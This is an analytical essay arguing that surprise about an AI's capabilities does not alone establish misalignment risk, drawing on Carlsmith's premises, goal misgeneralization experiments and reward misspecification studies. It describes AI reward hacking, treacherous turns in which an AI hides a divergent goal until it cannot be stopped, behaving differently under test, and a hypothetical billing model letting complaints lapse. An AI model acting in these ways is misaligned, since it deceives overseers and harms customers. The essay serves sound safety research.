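# Why Surprise About an AI's Capabilities Does Not by Itself Make the Case for Misalignment Catastrophe

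## The argument for catastrophe from misaligned AI, and what can surprise its developers

Misaligned AI has objectives that differ from the ones its developers intended. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that highly capable misaligned AI could permanently take control of the future away from people. Warnings about this often start instead from the fact that developers learn what large AI models can do after training them, and are sometimes surprised.

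Suppose an electricity company trains a language model to answer customers' questions about their bills. A few weeks after launch, an engineer notices that the model can also use the half-hourly meter readings on each account to work out which days a house stood empty. Nobody trained it to do this or thought to test for it. How worried should the company be?

Suppose an engineer discovers that a utility company's customer service model can tell from meter readings when a house is empty. This is somewhat worrying even if the model is only trying to give good answers. For example, a burglar with a stolen login could ask it for a list of empty houses, or it could explain a low bill by writing "you were away from 3 to 17 August" in a letter that goes to the wrong address. Now suppose the company scored the model during training by how many complaints it closed, and the model has started to schedule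 callbacks for hours when nobody is home, so that complaints lapse. Here the trouble comes from what the model uses its ability for, which the engineer's discovery gave no hint of.

### Ability, objective and three kinds of harm

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, whatever it actually tries to do. Its objective, or goal, is the outcome its behaviour aims at, as shown by which options it picks when it has several. The billing model has the same capability whether it uses the meter data to warn a customer about a heater she left running or to dodge her complaint. Having a goal in this sense does not imply having an inner life. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that the worry does not depend on AI systems becoming conscious or having humanlike desires.

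Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI hazards, attributes this risk to human intent and notes that the system may work exactly as designed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that advanced AI that shares our goals would still pose a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. Techniques that make a model follow its user's requests more reliably also make it more useful to a user planning a burglary.

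An accident is harm done by a system that pursues the intended goal but errs, or that people have set up wrongly or given bad information. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call the nearest category "mistakes". Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They trace mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and conclude that making systems more capable is a major part of the remedy. If so, an unexpected gain in ability could make some accidents rarer. It could also cause new ones, since operators would not have written rules for an ability they did not know the model had.

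Misalignment is a mismatch between a system's objectives and those its developers intended. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the most useful definition of misaligned behaviour in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defines it as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. In his example, a system built to make money on the stock market misjudges a stock and loses money. The designers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what they wanted, so its behaviour was incompetent rather than misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, and to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

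The distinction is less clear than the trading example suggests. Given its false belief about the stock, the system would have served its owners better by trying to lose money, so in one sense it was trying to do something they did not want. Carlsmith raises this objection himself and admits that he has no rigorous account of when to blame a system's objectives and when to blame something else. He also distinguishes "unintended" from "unforeseen", using the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its designers did not foresee its every move, but they intended the strong play those moves produced.

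Shah and colleagues, safety researchers at DeepMind, define misalignment differently. They count harm as misalignment when the system "knowingly" causes it against the developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any cause within the system or its training. A loan-scoring model with a statistical bias against minority applicants is misaligned by their definition. By Carlsmith's, the answer would depend on whether the bias comes from the model's objectives or from errors in its estimates. Carlsmith's definition suits the argument for catastrophe better, because that argument depends on the objectives AI systems have.

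### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument has many versions. Carlsmith's is useful because he wrote out every step and gave each a probability. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones above it are true. The percentages are his credences from 2021.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with a certain set of properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And the model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. (65%)
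2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so because of problems with their objectives and that still look attractive enough to deploy. (40%)
4. Some APS systems, once deployed, do meet inputs on which problems with their objectives lead them to seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggests combined damage of over $1 trillion as a mark, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. (65%)
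5. Some of this power-seeking grows, taken together, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (40%)
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. (95%)

Multiplying the credences gives about 5%. Carlsmith's low-end and high-end values gave results from roughly 1% to 40%, and in a May 2022 note he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

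Power-seeking is central to the argument because most misaligned behaviour would stay local. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This may do a lot of harm, but people can notice it and step in. A system trying to gain or keep power would work against them. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up.

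The premises about objectives draw on two older theses. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, though philosophers dispute how far it holds for the goals that real systems will have. The orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, presents this as a claim about which designs are possible, not a prediction about which ones people will want to build. The thesis therefore implies that a highly intelligent machine need not be benevolent, but it gives no reason by itself to expect a harmful one.

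Of the six premises, premise 1 is about ability. It requires the systems to have objectives, since a planner has to plan towards something, but the intended objective would do as well as any other. Premise 2 concerns what people will choose to build and deploy. Premise 5 depends on how the systems' power compares with the human effort to rein them in, and premise 6 is a value judgement. Problems with objectives enter in premises 3 and 4, which also involve deployment. In premise 3, the faulty system must look good enough to release, and in premise 4, it must then encounter the inputs that bring out the fault.

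Carlsmith's numbers allow a rough estimate of how far capability alone can raise the probability of catastrophe. If a surprising discovery made premises 1 and 2 certain, the other four credences would multiply to about 10%, double the original figure. If it also made premise 5 certain, because a system with hidden abilities is harder to stop, the result would be about 25%. Nearly all of the remaining doubt would come from premises 3 and 4. If premise 3 is false, the argument fails however capable the systems are, although Carlsmith allows that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe in ways his premises leave out.

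The calculation assumes that the discovery doesn't change how likely premises 3 and 4 are, and a defender of the argument from surprise should contest that assumption. In present-day machine learning, Carlsmith writes, people set the architecture, size and training process, but the resulting system is still in many respects a black box. They have to run experiments to find out what it knows, what it can do and how it is likely to behave. Developers who were wrong about a system's abilities may for the same reason be wrong about its objectives, so a surprising ability is some evidence of other problems. The strength of that evidence depends on whether errors about abilities and errors about objectives tend to occur together.

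### Surprise about ability and surprise about goals

A capability surprise occurs when developers find that a system can do something they did not expect. Shah and colleagues reviewed published reports of abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, and found that big jumps are rare. Performance averaged over many tasks tends to rise smoothly. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, but most of the reported jumps are no larger than 50 percentage points, and the review found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. The two cases it describes came with roughly a tenfold or greater increase in training compute. Shah and colleagues add a caveat that applies to the electricity company. Many of these studies keep fixed the way people prompt and equip a model, but outsiders may find a better way to use a model that is already on the market. Its users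 would then have an ability that no one has tested for safety.

A goal surprise occurs when developers find that a system pursues a goal they did not expect. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. The system learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept collecting them in a new environment with no monsters, where this wasted effort. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The example is harmless, but Bales and colleagues think such tendencies might be hard to anticipate before deployment, in which case developers' good intentions would not be enough.

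Either surprise can happen without the other, and the billing model can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Developers foresaw the goal | Developers did not foresee the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers foresaw the ability** | The model explains bills and aims to explain them correctly. | The model explains bills, and aims to close complaints whether or not it has solved them. |
| **Developers did not foresee the ability** | The model can tell when a house is empty, and uses this only to warn customers about appliances they left on. | The model can tell when a house is empty, and calls customers back when they are out so that their complaints lapse. |

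The engineer's discovery puts the model in the bottom row but does not show which column it belongs in. The burglar and the stray letter are both possible in the bottom left cell, where the model has the goal its developers intended. The top right cell contains a misaligned model with no new ability.

The thesis consists of two claims about this table. The sufficiency claim is that a capability surprise is not sufficient for the misalignment case, because knowing that a system can do more than anyone expected is not by itself a reason to accept premises 3 and 4. Supporters of this claim can add a small proof that a wider set of options does no harm when the system ranks outcomes as its developers would. The necessity claim is that a goal surprise is necessary for the misalignment case, so a catastrophe of this kind requires a system to aim at something its developers did not expect.

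The two claims are independent. Suppose a company knows that its system has a dangerous objective and deploys it anyway, because a rival is about to release something similar. The goal surprises no one, but catastrophe may still follow. That would make the necessity claim false without affecting the sufficiency claim. Carlsmith allows for such a case, since he counts power-seeking as unintended even when the designers thought it likely and went ahead. When he restates premise 3, he adds "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this", so their ignorance is possible but not required.

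Growing ability might also regularly change what systems aim at, in ways developers don't foresee. A capability surprise would then be a good reason to expect a goal surprise too. That would undermine the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim, because every catastrophe would still involve an unforeseen goal. On a strong reading of instrumental convergence, great enough ability makes even an ordinary, fully expected goal dangerous. That reading puts both claims in doubt, unless the drive for power itself counts as the unforeseen goal.

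## Why an unexpected ability in the service of the intended goal is not misalignment

The best case for the sufficiency claim starts from a short proof. A new ability adds to a system's options, which are the courses of action it can find and carry out. The intended ranking is the order in which the developers would place all possible outcomes, including those they have not thought of. If a system always picks the option with the best outcome by this ranking, and is right about where each option leads, then giving it more options cannot make its choice worse by that ranking.

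Let S be the system's old set of options, S′ the new set, and x the system's pick from S. The new ability removed no options, so x is still in S′. The system picks the option in S′ with the highest intended value, so its new pick ranks at least as high as x. In symbols, with v for intended value, max v over S′ ≥ max v over S whenever S′ contains S. The proof doesn't depend on what the developers expected, so it holds even if S′ is full of options that would astonish them.

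The engineer at the electricity company discovered that the billing model can detect which houses are empty. This is new information rather than a new action, but the proof covers both. New information makes conditional plans possible, such as phoning a customer in the morning unless she is away, and the plans that ignore the information are still available. Seeman (2013), in the game theory paper *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, credits Blackwell with the general result that information never has negative value for someone who decides alone.

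### One ability in four systems

Suppose the developers expect the billing model to have only one way of handling a complaint about a high bill. Option A is to explain the bill, and its intended value is 5. The unexpected ability to interpret meter readings adds three more options:

- B: find the cause and tell the customer that her water heater runs all night (intended value 9).
- C: book the complaint call for an hour when she is out, so that the complaint lapses and she loses her refund (−100).
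- D: switch off the supply to a house that looks empty, to save the customer money, when in fact someone is at home (−50).

Now consider four systems that have this ability.

| The system | Picks when only A is available | Picks from A, B, C and D | Intended value | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the intended ranking and true beliefs | A | B | 9 | None |
| Has the intended ranking, but wrongly believes D is worth 12 | A | D | −50 | Accident |
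| Obeys a manager who wants to hide overcharging and ranks C first | A | C | −100 | Misuse |
| Has its own objective, which gives C a value of 12 | A | C | −100 | Misalignment |

While A is the only option, all four systems behave alike, so no test from that period could tell them apart. Discovering that B, C and D are also possible does not change the relative odds of the four systems if each was equally likely to gain the new ability. AlphaGo's surprising moves, which Carlsmith counts as intended, belong in the first row.

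The discovery makes any existing doubt about the system's goal matter more. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that it has the misaligned system and a 90% chance that it has the first one. With only A available, the expected value is 5 either way. With all four options, it is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 100, or −1.9. The company gains from the new ability here only if the chance of misalignment is below about 3.7%. So a capability surprise can be a strong reason to investigate a system's goal, even though it is no evidence that the goal is wrong. The 10% has to be based on something else, unless surprising abilities and wrong goals tend to occur together, in which case the four systems were not equally likely to gain the ability.

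### What the proof assumes

The proof requires true beliefs, and a larger option set gives false beliefs more chances to cause harm. Suppose each new option is worthless, but there is a 1% chance that the system overrates it enough to prefer it to A. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with 10 new options and about 63% with 100. A system that never misjudges an option by more than some amount e can lose at most 2e by gaining options. But the second system in the table misjudges D by 62 points, and one would expect errors of that size with unfamiliar options.

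The ranking also has to stay the same when the available options change. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) describes someone who chooses tea when the choice is between tea and a cookie, but chooses both when coffee is also offered. By the usual standard this is irrational, since the coffee should make no difference. People do this anyway, sometimes because they treat a new option as information about the old ones.

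Some respectable decision rules have the same defect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes a rule that minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the extra cost compared with the option that turns out to be cheapest. Suppose the billing model uses this rule to recommend tariffs. Tariff X costs £100 in a mild winter and £400 in a cold one, and tariff Y costs £300 in either. The largest regret is £100 for X and £200 for Y, so the model recommends X. The company then adds tariff Z, which costs £900 in a mild winter and £100 in a cold one. The largest regrets become £300 for X, £200 for Y and £800 for Z, so the model switches to Y. If the two winters are equally likely, adding Z raises the customer's average cost by £50, even though the model never recommends Z.

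Developers may also have no intention at all about some of the new options. Carlsmith asks whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a particular way to an asteroid impact, and allows that the question may have no answer. He suggests asking instead whether the behaviour would be unwanted. The intended ranking likewise depends on what developers would want, so it idealises what they have in mind. But a system can be safe without knowing the whole ranking. Carlsmith imagines systems that shut down in a controlled way, or ask the relevant people, when they receive an input their designers did not plan for. A billing model that stuck to A until someone approved B would give up 4 points for a while and avoid the other two options.

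The result also concerns a single decision-maker. When other people react to what a system can do, extra options can hurt. Seeman describes a game in which two players each decide whether to factor a large number. A player who factors it gets 1. If only one of them does the work, the other gets 3, and if neither does, both lose 10. The first player has an ordinary computer that cannot factor the number, and the second has a quantum computer that can. The second player therefore has to do the work, and the first gets 3. If the first player also gets a quantum computer, new equilibria appear in which he gets only 1, because he can no longer credibly refuse to do the work. Seeman concludes that the first player would turn down a free quantum computer.

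Thomas Schelling had made the general point decades earlier. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005), a summary of the economics award he shared that year, credits him with explaining why it can be advantageous to limit one's own alternatives, "literally to burn one's bridges".

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a laboratory finds that its system can break into foreign computer networks. Even if the system has exactly the goal its developers intended, they may end up worse off, because a rival government now has a reason to strike first or to rush out a less careful system of its own. Seeman also reports Neyman's result that extra information cannot lower a player's payoff in equilibrium if the other players do not know about it. He proves that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player cannot lose by improving his own payoffs. The danger is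 greatest where the parties have some interests in common and each can see what the others are able to do.

Accidents and misuse can still be serious. The misused system in the table does as much damage as the misaligned one, and −100 could just as well stand for a pandemic. The option-set argument sorts harms by their cause, which matters because the remedies differ. Better information about who was at home would have prevented D, and a check on the manager's authority would have stopped his version of C. Neither remedy would stop a system whose own goal is for complaints to lapse. The misused and misaligned systems are harder to tell apart from the outside, since both make the same phone call.

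### Two dimensions of robustness

Machine learning researchers usually treat robustness as a single measure of how well a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. In 2019 Vladimir Mikulik proposed splitting it into two dimensions: whether the system's abilities carry over to the new situation, and whether its alignment does. A system whose abilities fail gets confused, while one that keeps its abilities but loses its alignment competently pursues the wrong thing.

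In the one-dimensional picture, more robustness is always better, but in Mikulik's, robust abilities are good only when alignment is robust too. We would rather some systems be totally confused than skilfully pursue the wrong objective. The misaligned billing model, for example, is harmless as long as it cannot work out when anyone is home. Mikulik admitted that his two dimensions, unlike the usual single score, had no obvious measure, and researchers have since tried to develop one.

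### Experiments that separate skill from goal

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the program has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, then moved it to random places. The program still made its way competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. It had learned to go right, which during training had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

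When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. So this wrong goal was easy to prevent for anyone who had already thought of the difference between moving right and reaching the coin.

The agent's wrong goal also differed slightly from the one its training signals favoured. The training method uses two learned components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how good the current situation is. The critic gave its highest values to being next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

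In another game, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chests, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons in its own inventory display. In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was not an obvious mistake, because training had not settled whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

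Langosco and colleagues also devised a formal test for Mikulik's distinction. They compared two explanations for a recorded path through a small grid, one in which an agent pursuing some goal produced it and one in which a mechanical "device" with no goal did. They counted a failure as goal misgeneralization when the reward was low and the agent explanation fitted better. The method gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for a policy that went efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Later researchers have used simpler checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which again uses keys and chests, counts the keys the agent carries. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys is probably collecting them for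 their own sake and has not simply lost the ability to play.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The system must competently do the wrong thing and also be capable of doing the right thing in the new situation, meaning that a little retraining or a better prompt would get it to do so. This usefully excludes systems that fail because they can't do the intended task.

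Shah and colleagues' clearest case is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a bad order, the agent followed it and collected penalties, even though it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. The researchers found this failure in a system that another team had built for a different purpose.

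The shield-collecting agent that Bales and colleagues describe comes from the same paper. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step games, in which it often destroyed all the monsters early on. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved properly. The researchers also showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer first asked for their values. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it often asked what 6 was before giving the answer.

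In these experiments the environment changed while the agent's abilities mostly stayed the same, so its goal was surprising but its capabilities were not. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better, so the goal of chopping as fast as possible led to the same behavior as the goal of chopping sustainably. Once it became good at chopping, it usually destroyed the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. Its growing ability triggered the failure, but only because its earlier experience had never distinguished its goal from the intended one.

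Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in real systems. The examples do show that a system can be skilled but pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, even when every reward during training is correct.

### What later work on language models adds

These agents are several generations old, and their worlds were tiny. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions whose first choice was always correct. They rewarded only correct answers. Then they shuffled the positions and tested the models on 135 new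 problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B picked the first choice 94% of the time, compared with 26% after ordinary training, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

Some of the models still worked out the right number in their written reasoning, then selected the first choice anyway. For Qwen2.5 3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, an automatic check of the final number found this in 19% of answers, while a second language model acting as judge found it in 66%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both measures rose sharply from a few percent or less. The larger Qwen models were mostly unaffected, but size alone doesn't explain this, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was affected much less than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

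One of Mishra and colleagues' smaller tests shows how inferring goals from behaviour can mislead. They gave a Qwen model that had learned to favour the first position a choice between honest work and something harmful. It chose harm in 84% of 50 samples when the harmful option came first, and never when it came second. Anyone who had seen only the first arrangement might have mistaken the model's preference for the first position for a preference for harm. Mishra and colleagues stress that this was a single prompt. They also found that more training on shuffled questions removed the habit from some models but left it in others, particularly on topics outside maths.

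*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow topic, such as giving harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave broadly. These models end up with wrong goals for many tasks, not just for one game like the coin-chasing agent.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure dominates as models improve. The researchers ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way, and variance, the tendency to go wrong differently each time. They associate bias with misalignment and variance with industrial accidents. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, variance made up a larger share of errors the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger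 Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier. The researchers expect future AI to sometimes cause accidents but to be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

That would be welcome support for taking accidents seriously, but the inference is shaky because the measure is a share of total error, so it can be high even when the error is tiny. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection, and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent and that the study basically assumes away deceptive schemers. A second essay, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experimental results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested. In any case, bias is a poor measure of misalignment. The billing model that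 always takes D to be 12 would make the same error every time, even though its goal is the intended one.

Hägele and colleagues qualify the finding because they think their tasks had no meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Where there is such a gap, they worry that it would come to cause most of the errors as models get better at everything else.

### Better beliefs and a wrong goal

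*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why one would expect this. It considers a system that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the state of the world that will follow from an action, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted states. The system predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, scores the outcomes, and carries out a sequence that scores well. In the option-set argument's terms, the transition model supplies the beliefs and the reward model supplies the ranking.

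Improving the transition model would probably make the system less likely to act incompetently in new situations. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the improvement can worsen goal misgeneralization, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which normally help a system generalize may be useless or harmful when its goal is wrong.

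The billing example can show both effects. If the mistaken system, which believes D is worth 12, gets an accurate picture of who is at home, it learns that D is worth −50 and picks B, so the outcome improves from −50 to 9. Suppose the misaligned system wrongly believes that lapsed complaints reopen automatically, so it values C at only 4. It picks B, for 9 points, and everyone is pleased with it. Correcting its belief also makes its knowledge more accurate, but it then picks C, and the outcome falls from 9 to −100.

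In some systems, better judgement reduces both failures of competence and goal misgeneralization. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Such an agent may chase a target that does not exist or that it could never reach, and a more accurate estimate leads it to reject these targets. This is compatible with what Ngo and colleagues say, because the agent pursues the wrong target as a result of a false belief about what is possible. Correcting the belief removes that target, but it would not remove one that the agent could reach and that its reward model wrongly scored highly.

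## When an unexpected ability exposes a goal that was wrong from the start

The option-set proof applies only to a system that ranks outcomes as its developers would. People who think a capability surprise is reason enough to worry can accept the proof and answer that nobody knows how to build such a system. On this view, developers train AI on what they can measure or describe, which always leaves something out, so the system's goal is flawed from the start. The flaw does little harm while the system's abilities are limited, but an unexpected ability could make it more harmful. An engineer who discovers one therefore has reason to worry even without learning anything new about the system's goal.

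### The AI that learned to make people smile

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes this view in detail. A context disaster happens when an AI system that did good while it was weak does harm after it becomes more capable. In Arbital's deliberately oversimplified example, programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. At first it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Then it gains control of simple robots and learns that tickling people also produces smiles. The programmers change its goal to rule this out.

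Later the AI reads Wikipedia and works out that heroin would make people extremely "happy", as its goal defines the word. It remembers the tickling episode and predicts that the programmers would change its goal again if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves as reassuringly as it can. Eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular computers that meet its definition of happiness using as few resources as possible but feel nothing.

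Arbital divides such failures into three classes. In "more options, more problems", the system's preferred option is good when it has few to choose from and bad when it has many. Patching makes this more likely. When the programmers ruled out tickling, they blocked one route to easy smiles but left the system with just as much incentive to find others.

A "treacherous turn", a term Arbital takes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, happens when an AI system realises before its programmers do that its goal differs from theirs, and behaves as they would like until they can no longer stop it. Carlsmith repeats a story about a related but very primitive behaviour. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced, so after each mutation he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it bred faster than its parent.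 The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. His test favoured any organism that behaved differently while he was measuring it, so this happened without the organisms planning anything or knowing that Ofria existed.

Arbital's last class, "revving into the red", covers cases in which harder thinking pushes some part of the system into untested conditions. Suppose a system treats simpler theories of the universe as more probable, and acts sensibly while it considers only ordinary theories. Once it can imagine universes vastly larger than ours, tiny probabilities of enormous effects may start to dominate its decisions. This example doesn't fit neatly into the division between abilities and goals, because the developers could know exactly which outcomes the system prefers and still not foresee how it would treat far-fetched possibilities.

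### A condition for context disasters

Arbital also gives a formal condition, which is easy to simplify. Let U be how much the system likes an option and V how good the option is for people, with V = 0 for never running the system at all. Let x₁ be the option the system likes best in its original small set, and x₂ the one it likes best in the larger set. The "more options" failure occurs when

V(x₁) > 0 and V(x₂) < 0.

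U stays the same throughout. The misaligned billing model meets this condition because the value of its choice fell from 5 to −100 when its options grew.

Arbital's full version treats these values as expectations and separates the programmers' expectations from the system's. In the "more options" case, the programmers and the system both expect x₁ to turn out well. In a treacherous turn, the programmers expect a good outcome, but the system already expects one that people would consider bad. The two conditions are otherwise the same, but this difference matters a great deal for testing.

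John Danaher, who writes on the ethics of technology, described an objection that many people find natural, which is that developers can test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it is friendly. Arbital replies that testing a weak AI in a laboratory gives no statistical guarantee about a strong one outside it, just as samples from one barrel give none about another. Still, the two systems might be similar, so tests can provide some evidence about a system that isn't trying to pass them.

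A system that does try to pass them is a harder case. In a reply to Danaher that Arbital quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion. You can't reassure yourself by asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because a con man would hand them over too. Danaher worried that, by this reasoning, no evidence could ever show an AI to be safe. Arbital answers that the problem affects only short-term outward behaviour. Developers could still learn something from a record of the system's reasoning, if the record would capture its first intention to hide anything.

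If an AI that behaved well during development does harm once it is powerful, Arbital reports that people who expect alignment to be difficult would say our shock should be about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. They can already list many reasons why it might happen. That number reflects their attitude and isn't a measurement, and someone who expects training to capture human goals fairly well would give a higher one.

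Even so, the answer is awkward for the idea that catastrophe needs an unforeseen goal, because it implies that developers should expect a flawed goal. But they can expect a flaw without foreseeing which one, just as a publisher can be confident that a 900-page book contains a misprint without knowing which page it is on. The programmers in the story could be confident that "produce smiles" was a flawed goal without having thought of heroin.

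### Goodhart's law

Carlsmith explains why to expect such flaws. Developers usually give a system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The proxy accompanies good behaviour in the situations they have seen, but a system that pursues the proxy hard enough can do well on it without behaving well. This is Goodhart's law, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Carlsmith's human examples include railway builders who were paid by the mile and laid unnecessary track, and people who bred cobras after a government offered money for dead ones.

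Carlsmith's AI examples include a boat-racing system that learned to drive in circles, hitting the same green blocks again and again, because its designers had rewarded it for hitting them. In another, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping an object. Carlsmith admits that such problems are generally easy to fix in weak systems. But he thinks they arise because AI finds solutions people wouldn't think of, which is also what makes advanced AI useful. If developers can't tell how a system will achieve its objective, they can't tell how it might do so without giving them what they want.

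The best argument for treating a surprising ability as a warning about goals is that the developers can't have checked whether their proxy still works when the system uses a method they didn't think of.

Arbital adds a statistical reason, Goodhart's Curse. When a system picks the option with the highest proxy score, it tends to pick one that the proxy overrates. The effect grows with the number of options, but how much it matters depends on the errors. Suppose each option's true value is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error of the same size. The best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 options, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The proxy overrates the chosen option by more, but the option's true value has also doubled, so having more options still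 improves the result.

Now suppose that one option in 1,000 is an exploit, with a proxy score of 20 and a true value of −100. With 10 options, the chance that at least one is an exploit is about 1%, and the average true value of the system's choice is still slightly above zero. With 1,000 options, the chance is about 63% and the average is about −62. This change meets Arbital's condition for a context disaster, even though the proxy stays the same. Extra ability makes an imperfect goal dangerous when there are rare options that score very highly under the goal and that people would hate, so knowing that a goal is imperfect isn't enough to show that extra ability will make it dangerous.

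### Agents that got better at the wrong thing

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this directly. For four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game), they wrote nine proxy rewards that differed from the reward they treated as true, and trained agents of different strengths on the proxies. They define an agent's "optimization power" as the set of policies it can effectively search, which is close to an option set. They varied it mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

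The clearest example is a highway where cars merge from a side road. The true goal was short commutes and smooth driving, but the proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all cars. Small networks made a self-driving car merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the side road. This raised the average speed, because many more cars were on the highway than were waiting to join it, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

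Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward as agents became more capable, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt. The agents behaved acceptably until they reached some threshold, then began behaving in a qualitatively different way. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends would not catch every such case. They also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

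This can happen even when the proxy is not obviously poor. True and proxy reward were positively correlated in three of the four cases that Pan and colleagues checked. The highway was the exception, so that vivid example is not typical.

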